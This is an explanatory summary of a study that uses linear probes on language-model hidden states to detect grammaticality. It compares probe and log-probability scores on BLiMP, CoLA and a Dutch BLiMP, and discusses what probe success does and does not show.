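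In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to separate ordinary English sentences from copies in which they had inserted, deleted or shuffled a few words. Using six decoder-only models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, they then tested the probe on real grammaticality judgments and compared it with the average log-probability per token. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for Llama-3.1-8B. AUC is the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one, so guessing gives 0.5. BLiMP consists of sentence pairs that differ in one detail, such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself".

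| Test | Probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, correct within pairs | 0.78 | 0.84–0.85 |
| BLiMP, AUC | 0.60–0.61 | 0.76 |
| Acceptability (CoLA), AUC | 0.68–0.70 | 0.81–0.82 |
| Dutch version of BLiMP, correct within pairs | 0.84–0.85 | 0.76–0.77 |
| Dutch version of BLiMP, AUC | 0.61–0.63 | 0.65–0.66 |

The probe beats probability by the most when the two sentences in a pair use different words, which affect probability for reasons unrelated to grammar. It does worse than probability on the Dutch pairs and on pairs of grammatical sentences that differ only in plausibility, such as an actor winning "the award" or "the battle". Its scores correlate only weakly to moderately with probability (0.09 to 0.47 across models and English tests).

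This implies that the hidden states carry information about grammaticality that the probability of the whole string obscures, so a model that ranks sentences badly by probability may still distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical ones internally. The result doesn't establish that the model has a separate sense of grammar, or that it uses one to predict words. Every corrupted training sentence had an intact counterpart with mostly the same words, so the probe could learn to ignore topic and rare vocabulary and respond to local disruption. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on the hidden states. It would be evidence of use if deleting the probe's direction made the models worse at choosing between "are" and "is" than deleting comparable directions did.

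Their results show that a successful probe is a poor guide to where information is located. A probe limited to 0.01% of the neurons, about ten, still worked well, and they suggest that a handful of neurons may be enough to localise grammaticality. But probes on randomly chosen neurons also did much better than guessing, because the information is spread across so many neurons that a probe can work with only a few.
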